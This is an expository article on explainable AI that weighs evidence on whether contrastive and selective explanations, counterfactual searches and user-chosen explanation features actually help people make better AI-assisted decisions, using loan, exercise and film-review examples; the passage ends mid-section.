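# Are contrastive and selective explanations always better in AI-assisted decisions?

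## The claim, where it came from and how it can be tested

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends or makes a decision, and a person acts on the result, judges it or has to live with it. Loan approval and medical diagnosis are common examples. Many of these systems are hard to understand, even for the people who built them, so researchers in explainable AI (XAI) look for ways to give people the reasons behind an output. Much of the field holds that a good explanation should be contrastive and selective. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons one outcome occurred rather than a particular alternative, and a selective one includes only some of the reasons, chosen by a stated standard. This view comes from research on how people explain things to one another, and experiments with AI systems have since given it mixed support.

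### A loan refusal

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, describe a typical case. Jane, a sixty-seven-year-old retiree, applies for a loan to renovate her home. The bank's AI system turns her down, citing her credit score and financial history. Jane, who has always been careful with money, asks the bank's chatbot why, wondering whether it was her age, her retirement or something else in her profile.

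Jane is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Suppose the system only recommends a refusal and a loan officer makes the final decision. The officer is the decision-maker, and needs an explanation that helps to work out whether the recommendation is a mistake. Jane can't overrule the recommendation, but she wants to know what counted against her and perhaps what she could change. An explanation that serves her well may be useless to the officer, so results from one group don't automatically carry over to the other. The decision-makers in experiments also don't usually resemble loan officers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and 20 of them relied on laypeople or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

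Either reader could get several kinds of explanation. A feature-based explanation says how much each input contributed to the output, for example that Jane's income lowered her score a lot and her repayment record raised it a little. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, produce these explanations. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, call them unilateral because they support the AI's recommendation without comparing it with an alternative. An example-based explanation points to similar cases, such as another retired applicant whom the bank also refused. A complete explanation lists all the factors the AI used, again without comparison.

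A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the AI to give another output. For example, Jane would have got the loan if she had had a job and an income above some threshold. According to *Semantics and explanation* (2020), researchers proposed this form for people in Jane's position. It is closely related to the contrastive explanation, which compares the fact (what happened) with the foil (what the person had in mind instead).

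### Miller's review and the argument built on it

The case for contrastive and selective explanations rests largely on one long article, Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), which surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller objected that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although other disciplines had studied the question for decades. He drew four findings from the survey: people ask contrastive why-questions; they select a few causes, in a biased way; causes explain better than probabilities do; and explanation is social, a transfer of knowledge that depends on what the explainer thinks the other person believes.

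Designers took up contrast and selection in particular. Spelled out, the argument that leads from the review to a design rule runs like this:

1. When people ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened rather than something else.
2. People give, and expect, a few selected causes and not the full set.
3. Answers of this kind are shorter and easier to process.
4. So people will prefer them when an AI system does the explaining.
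5. So people will decide better with them.

Evidence supports the claims about contrastive questions and selected causes. Miller reports an experiment in which Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. Participants who described the robots mentioned more features, while those who explained the category picked out the features that set it apart from its rival. To illustrate selection, Miller uses a story about a fatal car accident. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but its causal chain contains more than 20 events and 30 causes, and people who explain the accident cite only a few of them. Likewise, people attribute the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger to faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the atmosphere, which was just as necessary but is present at every launch.

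The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no hidden alternative to contrast with the fact. A curious person may want to know how a fact came about, and then needs an unbroken causal story. If they are right, a curious Jane might be better off with something close to a complete explanation. This objection narrows the contrastive account of how people explain things but doesn't refute it.

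The support for the claim about ease is weaker than it seems. Part of it comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that answering a contrastive question only requires understanding the difference between two cases. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper by Miller and co-authors, repeats this point. For example, an explanation of why a classifier labelled an animal a beetle and not a spider can mention its six legs and leave out its eyes and wings. This saves effort for whoever produces the explanation, but whether it also saves effort for the reader depends on how much the reader has to fill in. Miller does say separately that complete explanations put too great a burden on people, and experiments can measure cognitive load, the mental effort that understanding an explanation takes.

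The steps before preference and better decisions describe how people explain things to each other. Those two steps predict what will happen when a machine explains its output to a person, and Miller words the prediction carefully. He thinks there is a case for expecting laypeople to find contrastive explanations "more intuitive and more valuable". In his introduction he calls the findings imperative in many applications, but in his conclusion he says only that they have the potential to improve explanations in many cases, and he warns that adopting them is not a straightforward step.

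Later authors often dropped the caution. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter of his online machine learning textbook, Christoph Molnar advises designers to "give only 1 to 3 reasons, even if the world is more complex". The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) says that explanations "need to be" contrastive, social and selective. Buçinca and colleagues instead formed a hypothesis about learning and tested it. They based it on the reasoning that contrastive explanations expose a gap in the reader's knowledge and are easier to parse.

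One reason to want such tests is that a human explainer knows things about the listener that a program may have to guess. In one experiment in Miller's review, participants explained why a boy called George had assaulted someone at school, and changed their explanations according to what they believed the listener already knew. Another reason is that listeners in a conversation can ask follow-up questions when a short answer misses the point, which Jane can't do with a fixed text on a screen. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), an early attempt to apply Miller's account to machine learning, recommended treating explanation as an interactive process.

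The weakest step is from people preferring an explanation to their making better decisions with it, and the review itself included some of the evidence against this step. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gave participants a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several together. People favoured the single disease. Many still did, though the preference was weaker, when she supplied figures that made the combination more likely. So people can prefer a simpler explanation even when it is less probable. In another study, by Kulesza and colleagues, users of a music recommender understood how it worked most accurately when its explanations were both correct and complete, though these explanations took more effort to follow.

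One finding does suggest that leaving things out can improve judgement. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. People made less extreme predictions when they were also given irrelevant facts about the student, as if those facts had diluted the useful information. But the added facts were irrelevant, whereas a complete explanation lists factors that the AI did use.

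### What the studies measure

Researchers test these predictions with several outcome measures, and much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from treating the measures as interchangeable.

Stated preference is what people say they like best. Ahn and colleagues measured it by having participants rank six explanations of the same decision. Perceived understanding is how well people think they understand the decision, usually measured on a rating scale. Ahn and colleagues concede that these ratings do not necessarily show how well people actually understand it.

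The other measures are based on what people do. Buçinca and colleagues define decision accuracy as the percentage of correct answers people give with the AI's help. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong advice that people follow. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right.

In an example with ten yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in seven. Person A follows the AI in those seven cases and in two of the three where it is wrong. A's accuracy is therefore 8/10, and A's overreliance is 2/3. The table adds three people who get the same advice but use it differently.

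| Person | Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 8/10 | 2/3 |
| B | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 6/10 | 3/3 |
| C | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 7/10 | 3/3 |
| D | 5 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 7/10 | 1/3 |

Two people can both follow an AI's recommendations nine times out of ten, and one can do better than the AI alone while the other does worse. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. How often people agree with the AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they decide. Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of how well they judge the AI's recommendations,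 because someone who accepts all of them can get the same score as someone who rejects four and is wrong about two of those. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy and 13 reported overreliance.

Even overreliance has more than one definition. Many experiments ask people for their own answer before showing the AI's advice because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person already agreed with the AI. Suppose A answered first and already had the wrong answer in one of the two mistakes, so the AI changed A's mind for the worse only once. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes the cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, and measures how often the person switched to the AI's answer. For A, that is 1/2. A formula in Raees and Papangelis divides by all cases of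 initial disagreement, including those where the AI was right. If A initially disagreed with the AI four times in total, A's overreliance drops to 1/4. The same ten decisions can therefore give 2/3, 1/2 or 1/4, so comparing overreliance figures across papers is risky without checking what the researchers divided by.

Trust calibration is how closely the extent to which people trust or follow the AI matches its reliability in the case at hand. The idea comes from research on industrial automation, where designers wanted to help operators decide when to rely on their equipment. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers in that field call trust calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers typically test for this by varying the system's trustworthiness and recording how much people rely on it.

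The words "in the case at hand" are needed because matching the AI's average reliability is not enough. Someone who followed the AI in seven of the ten cases, picked at random, would match that average but could expect to get only 5.8 cases right, compared with seven by accepting everything. Perfect calibration in the example means following the AI in all seven cases where it is right and in none of the others.

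Learning means getting better at the task without the AI's help. Buçinca and colleagues measured it by having participants work without the AI before and after a series of AI-assisted decisions, then comparing their later scores, adjusted for the earlier ones. High accuracy with the AI present does not show learning, since a person can score well by copying the AI's answers.

### Preferred, helpful, universally

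"Contrastive and selective explanations are better" can mean that people prefer them or that they are helpful. A ranking can settle the first claim, but the second needs evidence from decisions or learning, and one has to specify which. People sometimes dislike what helps them, as in earlier work cited by Buçinca and colleagues, where making people decide before they saw the AI's advice reduced overreliance but worsened their experience. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, tests preference and effectiveness as separate hypotheses. Participants preferred contrastive explanations in some scenarios and full ones in others.

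Ahn and colleagues ask whether the benefits of contrastive and selective explanations hold universally or only in particular contexts. Universality is the hardest part of the claim to establish. An average advantage in one experiment isn't enough, because the average may include people who did worse. A single solid counterexample would refute the universal claim, but such explanations could still help most people on most tasks. The result also depends on what the explanations are compared with, since an explanation can be better than none and still worse than a complete one.

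## What makes an explanation contrastive

Researchers call several kinds of explanation contrastive. All of them compare a fact with a foil, but two studies of "contrastive explanations" may have shown people quite different texts. Comparing contrastive explanations with other kinds therefore requires first deciding which ones count as contrastive.

### What a good answer has to cite

Changing the foil can turn a good explanation into a bad one, even though the fact stays the same. Lipton (2000) points out in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

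According to Lipton, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. His standard example is paresis, a partial paralysis that untreated syphilis can cause. If Smith has paresis and Jones doesn't, and only Smith had syphilis, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. Suppose Doe also had untreated syphilis but never developed paresis. Smith's syphilis doesn't explain this difference between him and Doe, even though it caused his paresis.

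The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser rule, that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. His example was his own decision to go to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash had invited him, and that invitation would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it counts as an explanation. His wish to be near friends doesn't count, because he had friends in both places. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, supposes that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it wouldn't explain why he chose Monash. Lipton's rule would exclude it, because the Oxford invitation would be its counterpart.

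In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants picked exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates. The unilateral explanation gives reasons under three headings: the intensity suits her fitness, the exercise serves both her goals, and it usually takes place in a group and can be done indoors. The contrastive explanation compares pilates with resistance training and gives only flexibility as a reason to prefer pilates. Resistance training can also be done indoors, so someone who was about to choose it learns nothing from being told that pilates can be.

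The contrastive text also includes the concession that resistance training may build muscle better. Lipton's rule doesn't require this, since it covers only causes that favour the fact. But he recognised that in real life there is seldom just one difference between fact and foil, and that some differences favour the fact while others favour the foil. He left open what an explanation should cite in such cases. The philosopher Hesslow, whose view Miller reviews, thought that the best explanation highlights the most differences, so on his view a contrastive explanation could be quite long. Contrast removes the reasons that fact and foil share, but someone still has to decide how many of the remaining reasons to show.

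Lipton also gives a practical argument for asking contrastive questions. Suppose a car gives off thick black smoke and its owner has a full list of the causes. Many of them are also causes of the car's normal running, so removing one at random may just stop the engine. Asking why the car smokes *instead of running properly* narrows the list to causes that a properly running engine lacks, including the fault. A complete explanation leaves a loan applicant in a similar position to the car owner with the full list if most of the listed factors would have been the same for a successful application.

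### Contrast as a filter

Lipton's rule comes from philosophy, and a program needs a more mechanical one. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff treats a contrastive question as a filter on the full explanation. His agents choose actions by working down a tree of goals, in which each goal branches into steps or alternative ways of reaching it. An explanation is a set of factors from the tree: goals the agent was pursuing, conditions that held or failed, and preferences between options.

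His example is an agent that fetches coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, using its own staff card or a colleague's. It can get decent coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in. Or it can buy good coffee at a shop. On this occasion Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. It gives six factors when asked why it picked up its own card, but two when asked why it picked up its own card *instead of a colleague's*.

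| Factor in the full answer | Kept? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The goal was kitchen coffee | No | Either card serves this goal |
| A staff card was available | No | Kitchen coffee requires this whichever card the agent uses |
| Ann was not in her office | No | This bears on where to get coffee, a choice higher up the tree |
| The agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No | This also bears on where to get coffee |
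| The agent had its own card | Yes | Only the chosen action depends on it |
| The agent preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes | This decided between the two cards |

The procedure finds the lowest point in the tree where the paths to fact and foil divide. It drops the goals and conditions that lie on both paths, along with any choices above the dividing point, and keeps what is relevant to the choice at that point or below it on the path to the fact. If the agent has already taken other steps, the procedure also drops the preconditions of those steps, on the assumption that a person who asks about this action found the earlier ones unsurprising.

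People often leave the foil out, so the program has to infer it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". This answers a listener who wondered why Elmo drank at all, but not one who wondered why he didn't have tea. "Because he hates tea" would answer the second listener but not the first.

When the foil is unstated, Winikoff's program cautiously lists every valid foil, roughly every action the agent could have started on instead, and keeps a factor if it belongs in the answer for any of them. In the coffee example this brings back all six factors. One possible foil is going to the shop, and the paths to the shop and the kitchen split at the top of the tree, so nothing gets filtered out. Even a person who asks "why your own card instead of going to the shop?" would get all six, including Ann's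 absence, which has nothing to do with the shop. The filter is coarser than Lipton's rule because it selects factors by their position in the tree.

To measure how much the filter usually shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, with two to five branches under every goal. He took these settings from an existing 22-node tree for an agent that makes pancakes. For every action in every tree, the program compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. When full explanations had more than ten factors, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length, so the saving increased with the length of the full explanation. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter for two existing trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics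 system.

These results concern questions with a known foil. Winikoff didn't report lengths for questions with an unstated foil, and in those cases a contrastive explanation may be no shorter, as the coffee example shows. The simulation also counted factors, and an explanation with only two factors can still be hard to follow if the reader had a different alternative in mind.

### The smallest change that flips the output

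Counterfactual explanations come from a different line of research, which was meant to give people something to act on without revealing how the system works inside. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan because their annual income was £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. The paper adds that all other inputs keep their values and that the change should ideally be as small as possible.

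The mathematics turns this into a search. Let x be the person's actual data, f the model, and y′ the output the person would have liked. The program looks for an altered input x′ that keeps this sum small:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from the target, y′. The term d(x, x′) measures how far x′ is from the real person, x. The weight λ sets the penalty for missing the target, and the program raises it step by step until the output for x′ is close enough to y′. The search varies the input and leaves the model unchanged.

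The answer then depends on how "small" is defined, since a pound of income and a year of repayments have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person in the data lies from the middle value, and then adding up the results. A change of a given size therefore counts for less when the input varies a lot between people. This measure also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

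Suppose a lender gives one point per £1,000 of income and two points per year without a missed payment, and approves anyone with 55 points. An applicant with £30,000 and five clean years has 30 + 10 = 40 points and gets a refusal. Raising income alone to £45,000 would bring the score to 55, and so would 12.5 clean years with the same income. If the median absolute deviations are £10,000 and three years, the distances are:

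- income: 15,000 / 10,000 = 1.5
- repayment record: 7.5 / 3 = 2.5

The income change is smaller, so the explanation cites income. If the applicants' incomes were more alike, with a deviation of £5,000, the income change would have a distance of 3.0. The explanation would then cite the repayment record, even though the applicant and the lender's rule had not changed.

The choice of distance measure also changes the contrast found in real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They then searched for the smallest change to a student's inputs that would make the network predict an exactly average result. One student, with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, had a slightly above-average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the search cut the grade average to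 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. After they rescaled each input by its spread, the search lowered the grade average only to 3.0 and cut the exam score to 34. For another student, the plain distance produced a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible.

In image classification, a small change that flips the output can explain nothing to a human reader. Searching for a counterfactual is nearly the same as searching for an adversarial perturbation, a change to an image that people can barely see but that makes the classifier give a completely different label.

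A counterfactual also leaves out most of the model. When the researchers restricted race to the two values in the data, the search changed Black students' race to white, which is evidence that the network treated them differently because of race. But a counterfactual that doesn't mention a feature isn't evidence that the model ignored it. If Jane's explanation mentions only her income, her age may still have counted against her, because the search may have left it out only because a smaller change to her income flipped the decision. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several counterfactuals, partly because a single one may cite something the person can't change.

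### Two options and more than two

Buçinca and colleagues note that people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, and that the distinction blurs in tasks with two classes. If the lender can only approve or refuse, "why a refusal?" has one possible foil, and any change that removes the refusal produces an approval. Telling the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough also explains that income is why the lender refused rather than approved.

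When there are more than two options, contrastive and counterfactual explanations can differ. Buçinca and colleagues imagine a clinician who has medication B in mind when the AI recommends medication A. The contrastive explanation is that B is viable for most patients and takes less time, but A is less likely to interact with the other drugs this patient takes. If there is also a medication C, which the system rates just below A, the smallest change to the patient's data that overturns the recommendation may well switch it to C. "With slightly lower blood pressure, the system would have recommended C" would be a correct counterfactual explanation, but it would not help a clinician who was thinking about B.

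A designer can fix part of this by setting B as the target of the search. The search might then show that the system would have recommended B if the patient took no other drugs. This points to the right factor, drug interactions, but leaves out B's advantage of a shorter treatment. The two kinds of explanation still differ, because a contrastive explanation compares two options for the actual patient, whereas a counterfactual one compares her with a hypothetical patient. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024) write in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* that contrastive explanations give the reason the fact occurred and the foil didn't, while counterfactual ones identify past events that would have brought the foil about.

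So experiments on loan approval or other yes-or-no decisions can't easily show which of the two helped. An experiment with seven exercises to choose from, like the one with Natalie, can separate their effects.

### Compared with what?

Both kinds of explanation involve a comparison. Researchers have called at least four types of comparison contrastive, and Jane could make any of them about her loan.

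| Compared with | Jane's question | What the comparison holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Another option | Why a refusal rather than a smaller loan? | Jane's data and the bank's system |
| Another person | Why me and not my neighbour, who got a loan? | Whatever Jane and the neighbour have in common |
| Her own past | Why now, when the bank lent to me ten years ago? | Whatever has stayed the same since |
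| A hypothetical self | Why this result and not the one I'd have had if I were still working? | Everything about Jane except her job and what comes with it |

The same fact can have different explanations depending on what it is contrasted with. Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years. It can't explain why the famine struck India rather than other countries that had the same drought. The explanation for that may be that India's government had failed to build up food reserves.

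Lipton thinks that comparisons with other people are often substitutes for comparisons we can't make. Someone asking about Smith really wants to know how his past would have differed if he had stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that, so they look at Jones instead. The comparison with Jones makes a vague question definite because it holds fixed everything the two men share, including things the questioner doesn't know about. But such a comparison is less useful when the two people differ in many ways. If Jane's neighbour is younger, earns more and has a longer repayment record, learning about the neighbour won't tell her which of these differences mattered. A comparison with her own past has a further weakness in the case of AI, since the bank may have replaced its system in the meantime.

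Contrastive explanation tools differ in what they compare. Buçinca and colleagues describe a system for recognising emotion in voices that shows how one recording differs from a similar recording with another label. Their own explanations compare two exercises for the same person. Because these comparisons differ, a good result for one tool is weak evidence that the other works.

### Where the foil comes from

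An AI system has to get the foil from somewhere, and designers have mostly used three sources.

The easiest way to choose the alternative is to take it from the model, using either the second-ranked output or the one that the smallest change to the input would produce. This requires nothing from the user, and according to Buçinca and colleagues it is the common practice in machine learning. They object that the model's second-ranked output may not be the alternative a person had in mind. If the AI recommends pilates and ranks swimming second, but the user was thinking of resistance training, explaining why pilates is better than swimming doesn't answer the user's question.

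Asking the user avoids this problem. The user first makes a choice, and the explanation compares the AI's recommendation with that choice. Winikoff also recommends letting users state the foil explicitly. Asking guarantees a real foil, but it adds a step to every decision, and people tend to dislike having to decide first. There is also nothing to contrast when the user and the AI agree. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who had picked the same exercise as the AI got a unilateral explanation instead.

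The third approach is to predict the foil. Buçinca and colleagues trained a separate model on earlier human decisions and used its prediction as the foil, which they presented to participants as the choice many people would make. Users don't have to make a choice of their own first. But the model predicts what an average person would choose, and an expert or an unusually confused beginner may have had a different choice in mind.

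A contrastive explanation with the wrong foil can omit the reason a person needs, whereas a complete explanation includes it, though it may be hard to find among the others. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation includes the fact that the first side was ready. The contrastive explanation assumed, without saying so, that the foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so it kept only the fact that the robot had a spatula. Anyone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake *now* got no answer, and Winikoff suspects that this is why participants in his later experiment preferred the full version.

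### A true statement about the model and a false belief about the world

Lipton's rule requires an explanation to cite causes, while a counterfactual search only finds what would change the model's output. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual statements require no knowledge of causes in the world. This is harmless for most loan applicants, because if the bank follows its model, whatever changes the output also changes the decision. It is riskier when the model only predicts an outcome, because what changes the prediction may not change the outcome.

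Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants to earn more. One group only considered nine factors. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group got the prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor. Some factors plausibly raise salaries, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely effects of a high salary, such as renting a penthouse, or have no obvious connection to it, such as owning an office plant. The explanation for the plant was that if Tom had owned one, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

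Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor goes along with a higher salary, and whether they would recommend that Tom act on it to earn more. The recommendation measured causal belief, since a person can think that penthouse tenants are rich without advising anyone to rent one to get rich.

People who saw the explanations recommended action more strongly than either of the other groups, whose recommendations did not differ significantly from each other. But they didn't rate the factors as significantly better predictors than people who saw only the AI's prediction did. A higher opinion of the factors' predictive power therefore can't account for how the explanations changed what people thought Tom should do. The effect on recommendations was fairly small, and it didn't appear for the degree or for the choice between public and private sector, where recommendations were already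 high.

In Lipton's terms, the participants had mixed up the fact that the system predicted a low salary with the fact that Tom earns one. The missing plant is a good contrastive explanation of the prediction because it helped cause it, and adding a plant would have changed the result. But it doesn't explain Tom's salary, which is all he cares about, because having a plant doesn't affect what employers pay.

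Nobody in the study received a feature-based or complete explanation, so it doesn't show that counterfactual explanations mislead people more than other kinds do. A list showing that office plants raised the predicted salary might have had the same effect. The researchers also made up the factors and presented them one at a time, and they suspect that explanations combining several factors would influence people less.

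Tešić and Hahn then tested a warning with 271 new participants. Half of them read a note that correlation doesn't imply causation. For those who would see explanations, the note added that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations described these correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Explanations again led to stronger recommendations among participants who hadn't read the note, but with the note, recommendations didn't differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction. The note didn't significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, so it seems to have corrected their causal belief without making them dismiss the AI's information altogether. However, the note had its own page and participants were reminded of it before the questions, so a line of small print under a real explanation would probably get less attention.

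## Choosing the reasons to show by what the user finds relevant

A contrastive explanation may still include more reasons than a designer has room to show, so a selective explanation needs a standard for choosing among them. Designers can use several standards, which can lead to very different explanations of the same decision.

### Four standards

Feature-based explanations usually show the factors that contributed most to the model's output. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes three other standards for selecting reasons from psychological research on how people choose which causes to mention. The first is relevance, or how important the recipient would consider a reason for the task. The second is abnormality, or how surprising the recipient would find it. Someone explaining a car crash, for example, is more likely to mention an unexpected lane change than driving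 at 75 mph on a motorway. The third is changeability, or whether the recipient can do something about a reason.

Suppose the bank's model took points off Jane's application for six things: her income (12 points), her age (10), her credit score (8), the amount she asked for (5), three recent credit applications (4) and the fact that she applied at two in the morning (3). An explanation with room for two reasons could then take any of these forms:

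| Standard | Reasons shown |
|---|---|
| Statistical weight | Income, age |
| Relevance to the loan officer | Income, credit score |
| Abnormality for the loan officer | Age, time of application |
| Changeability for Jane | Amount requested, recent credit applications |

All four reasons are true of the model and equally short. But a loan officer who reads about income and credit score will probably see nothing odd, while one who reads about age and the time of application may ask whether the bank should be using this model at all. How many reasons to show is a separate choice.

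Researchers define "relevance" in different ways. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that explains to students why a model predicts they will pass or fail an online course. A language model receives importance scores from a standard explanation tool, along with instructions based on one theory of how people select causes. The instructions for relevance are to choose causes that the student doesn't already know about. Those for abnormal conditions are to choose unusual, recent causes that the student can control, and others are to choose causes that are statistically relevant or necessary for the outcome. Lai and colleagues define relevant reasons as the ones that match what the user already thinks is important. They point out that abnormality can be the reverse of this, so "relevance" in *iLLuMinaTE* may be closer to what they call abnormality.

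### From a user's input to a filtered explanation

Lai and colleagues tested selection by relevance on an easy task, judging whether a film review is positive or negative. They trained their AI on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 85.2% of new reviews correctly. Their method has four steps:

1. LIME scores how much each word pushed the AI towards "positive" or "negative". The display highlights the ten highest-scoring words, in blue for positive and red for negative.
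2. The user gives input on ten sample reviews, which the program chooses because their important words recur in many other reviews. With open-ended input, the user writes down words that matter for judging the review. With critique-based input, the user agrees or disagrees with each word the AI highlighted.
3. A second, much simpler model learns from roughly 100 of these judgements to predict whether the user would find a new word relevant. It represents words as lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses, so a user who picked "excellent" will probably also be credited with "superb".
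4. When the user gets a new review, the program greys out any highlighted word that this second model predicts the user would find irrelevant. The AI's verdict on the review stays the same.

The second model also needs examples of irrelevant words, so the researchers used a random sample of words that the user hadn't picked. They didn't use the words that users had rejected in their critiques, because people tended to reject any word whose sentiment was the opposite of the review's overall sentiment, such as "bad" in a positive review.

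The method can grey out a word the AI used, but it can't highlight a word the AI ignored, even if the user thinks that word is important. Greyed-out words stay readable. Lai and colleagues considered hiding them, which would have simplified the display but removed information about how the AI works. Their experiments therefore tested a fairly mild form of selection.

### When people give their own input

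The first experiment had 118 participants, recruited in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. One group gave open-ended input, another gave critiques, and a control group gave no input and saw the original highlights. All participants then judged the same 20 reviews with the AI's help. The AI was wrong about half of these, far more often than usual, which gave the researchers enough mistakes to measure overreliance.

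Selection didn't improve people's decisions. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.09) or overreliance (p = 0.06), and the open-ended group tended to do worst on both. Participants who had given input rated the AI as more helpful and felt they understood it better, although this last difference was borderline in the open-ended group. They also found the study more mentally demanding, probably because they had ten extra reviews to work through.

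The open-ended group's results may have suffered from poor input. These participants named 11.1 different words on average, while those who gave critiques approved 51.9. The open-ended group also named mostly positive words, and none of its ten most common choices was negative. The second model had so little to learn from that it made bad guesses, and "best" and "like" were among the words it most often greyed out. In one case, the AI had wrongly called a positive review negative. A participant in the open-ended group still saw "this" and "to" highlighted as signs of a negative review, while the version based on another participant's critiques greyed them out.

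The accuracy figures also depended heavily on the choice of reviews, because mistakes were concentrated in two of the 20.

### When the input comes from other people

For the second experiment, with 161 participants, Lai and colleagues pooled the critiques from the first by taking the majority verdict on each word, then trained a single model on the results. The new participants didn't have to give any input, and all those shown selective explanations saw the same words greyed out in a given review. Two groups judged randomly drawn reviews, one with the original highlights and one with selective ones. Two more groups did the same with the 20 reviews from the first experiment. The AI was again wrong half the time.

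| Outcome of selection | Own input, same 20 reviews | Others' input, random reviews | Others' input, same 20 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No significant change | Up from 74.6% to 81.8% | No significant change |
| Overreliance | No significant change | Down from 44.4% to 31.5% | No significant change |
| Perceived understanding | Higher, borderline for open-ended input | Higher | Higher |
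| Perceived usefulness | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Speed | Slightly faster, not significant | No significant change | No significant change |
| Workload | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |

With random reviews, people rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts when they had selective explanations, without rejecting more of its correct ones, which is what better trust calibration would look like. The published figures imply that they followed correct verdicts 95.1% of the time with selective explanations and 93.6% without.

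This is probably because the greyed-out words included many that had led the AI to wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the original highlights supported the correct answer. Greying out the irrelevant words raised this share to 43.5%, so the display gave less support to the wrong answer.

This also makes the result harder to interpret as evidence for selection. Unlike the originals, the selective explanations included the judgement of about 40 people on which words matter, and this worked a bit like a second opinion. Greying out the same number of words by some other standard might not have helped, and Lai and colleagues did not include a group to test this.

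The gain would also be smaller in ordinary use, because this AI is usually right. If people responded to correct and incorrect verdicts as they did in the experiment, but the AI was right 85.2% of the time, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%.

Removing the input phase eliminated both the extra workload and the higher ratings for usefulness. Lai and colleagues attribute those ratings to people having some control over the explanations. The small gain in speed probably came from practice on the sample reviews. Perceived understanding was the only benefit that appeared throughout.

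These results don't show that other people's input works better than one's own. The groups that gave their own input judged only the fixed set of 20 reviews, not random ones, and other people's input didn't improve decisions on that set either.

### Counterfactuals within the user's limits

Users can also shape a counterfactual explanation by limiting the search to changes they can make. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) compared two programs that allow this. DiCE, a standard generator, looks for counterfactuals that are close to the original input but different from one another. UFCE, which Suffian had developed earlier, looks for the nearest workable counterfactual within the user's limits by changing one, two or three factors at a time.

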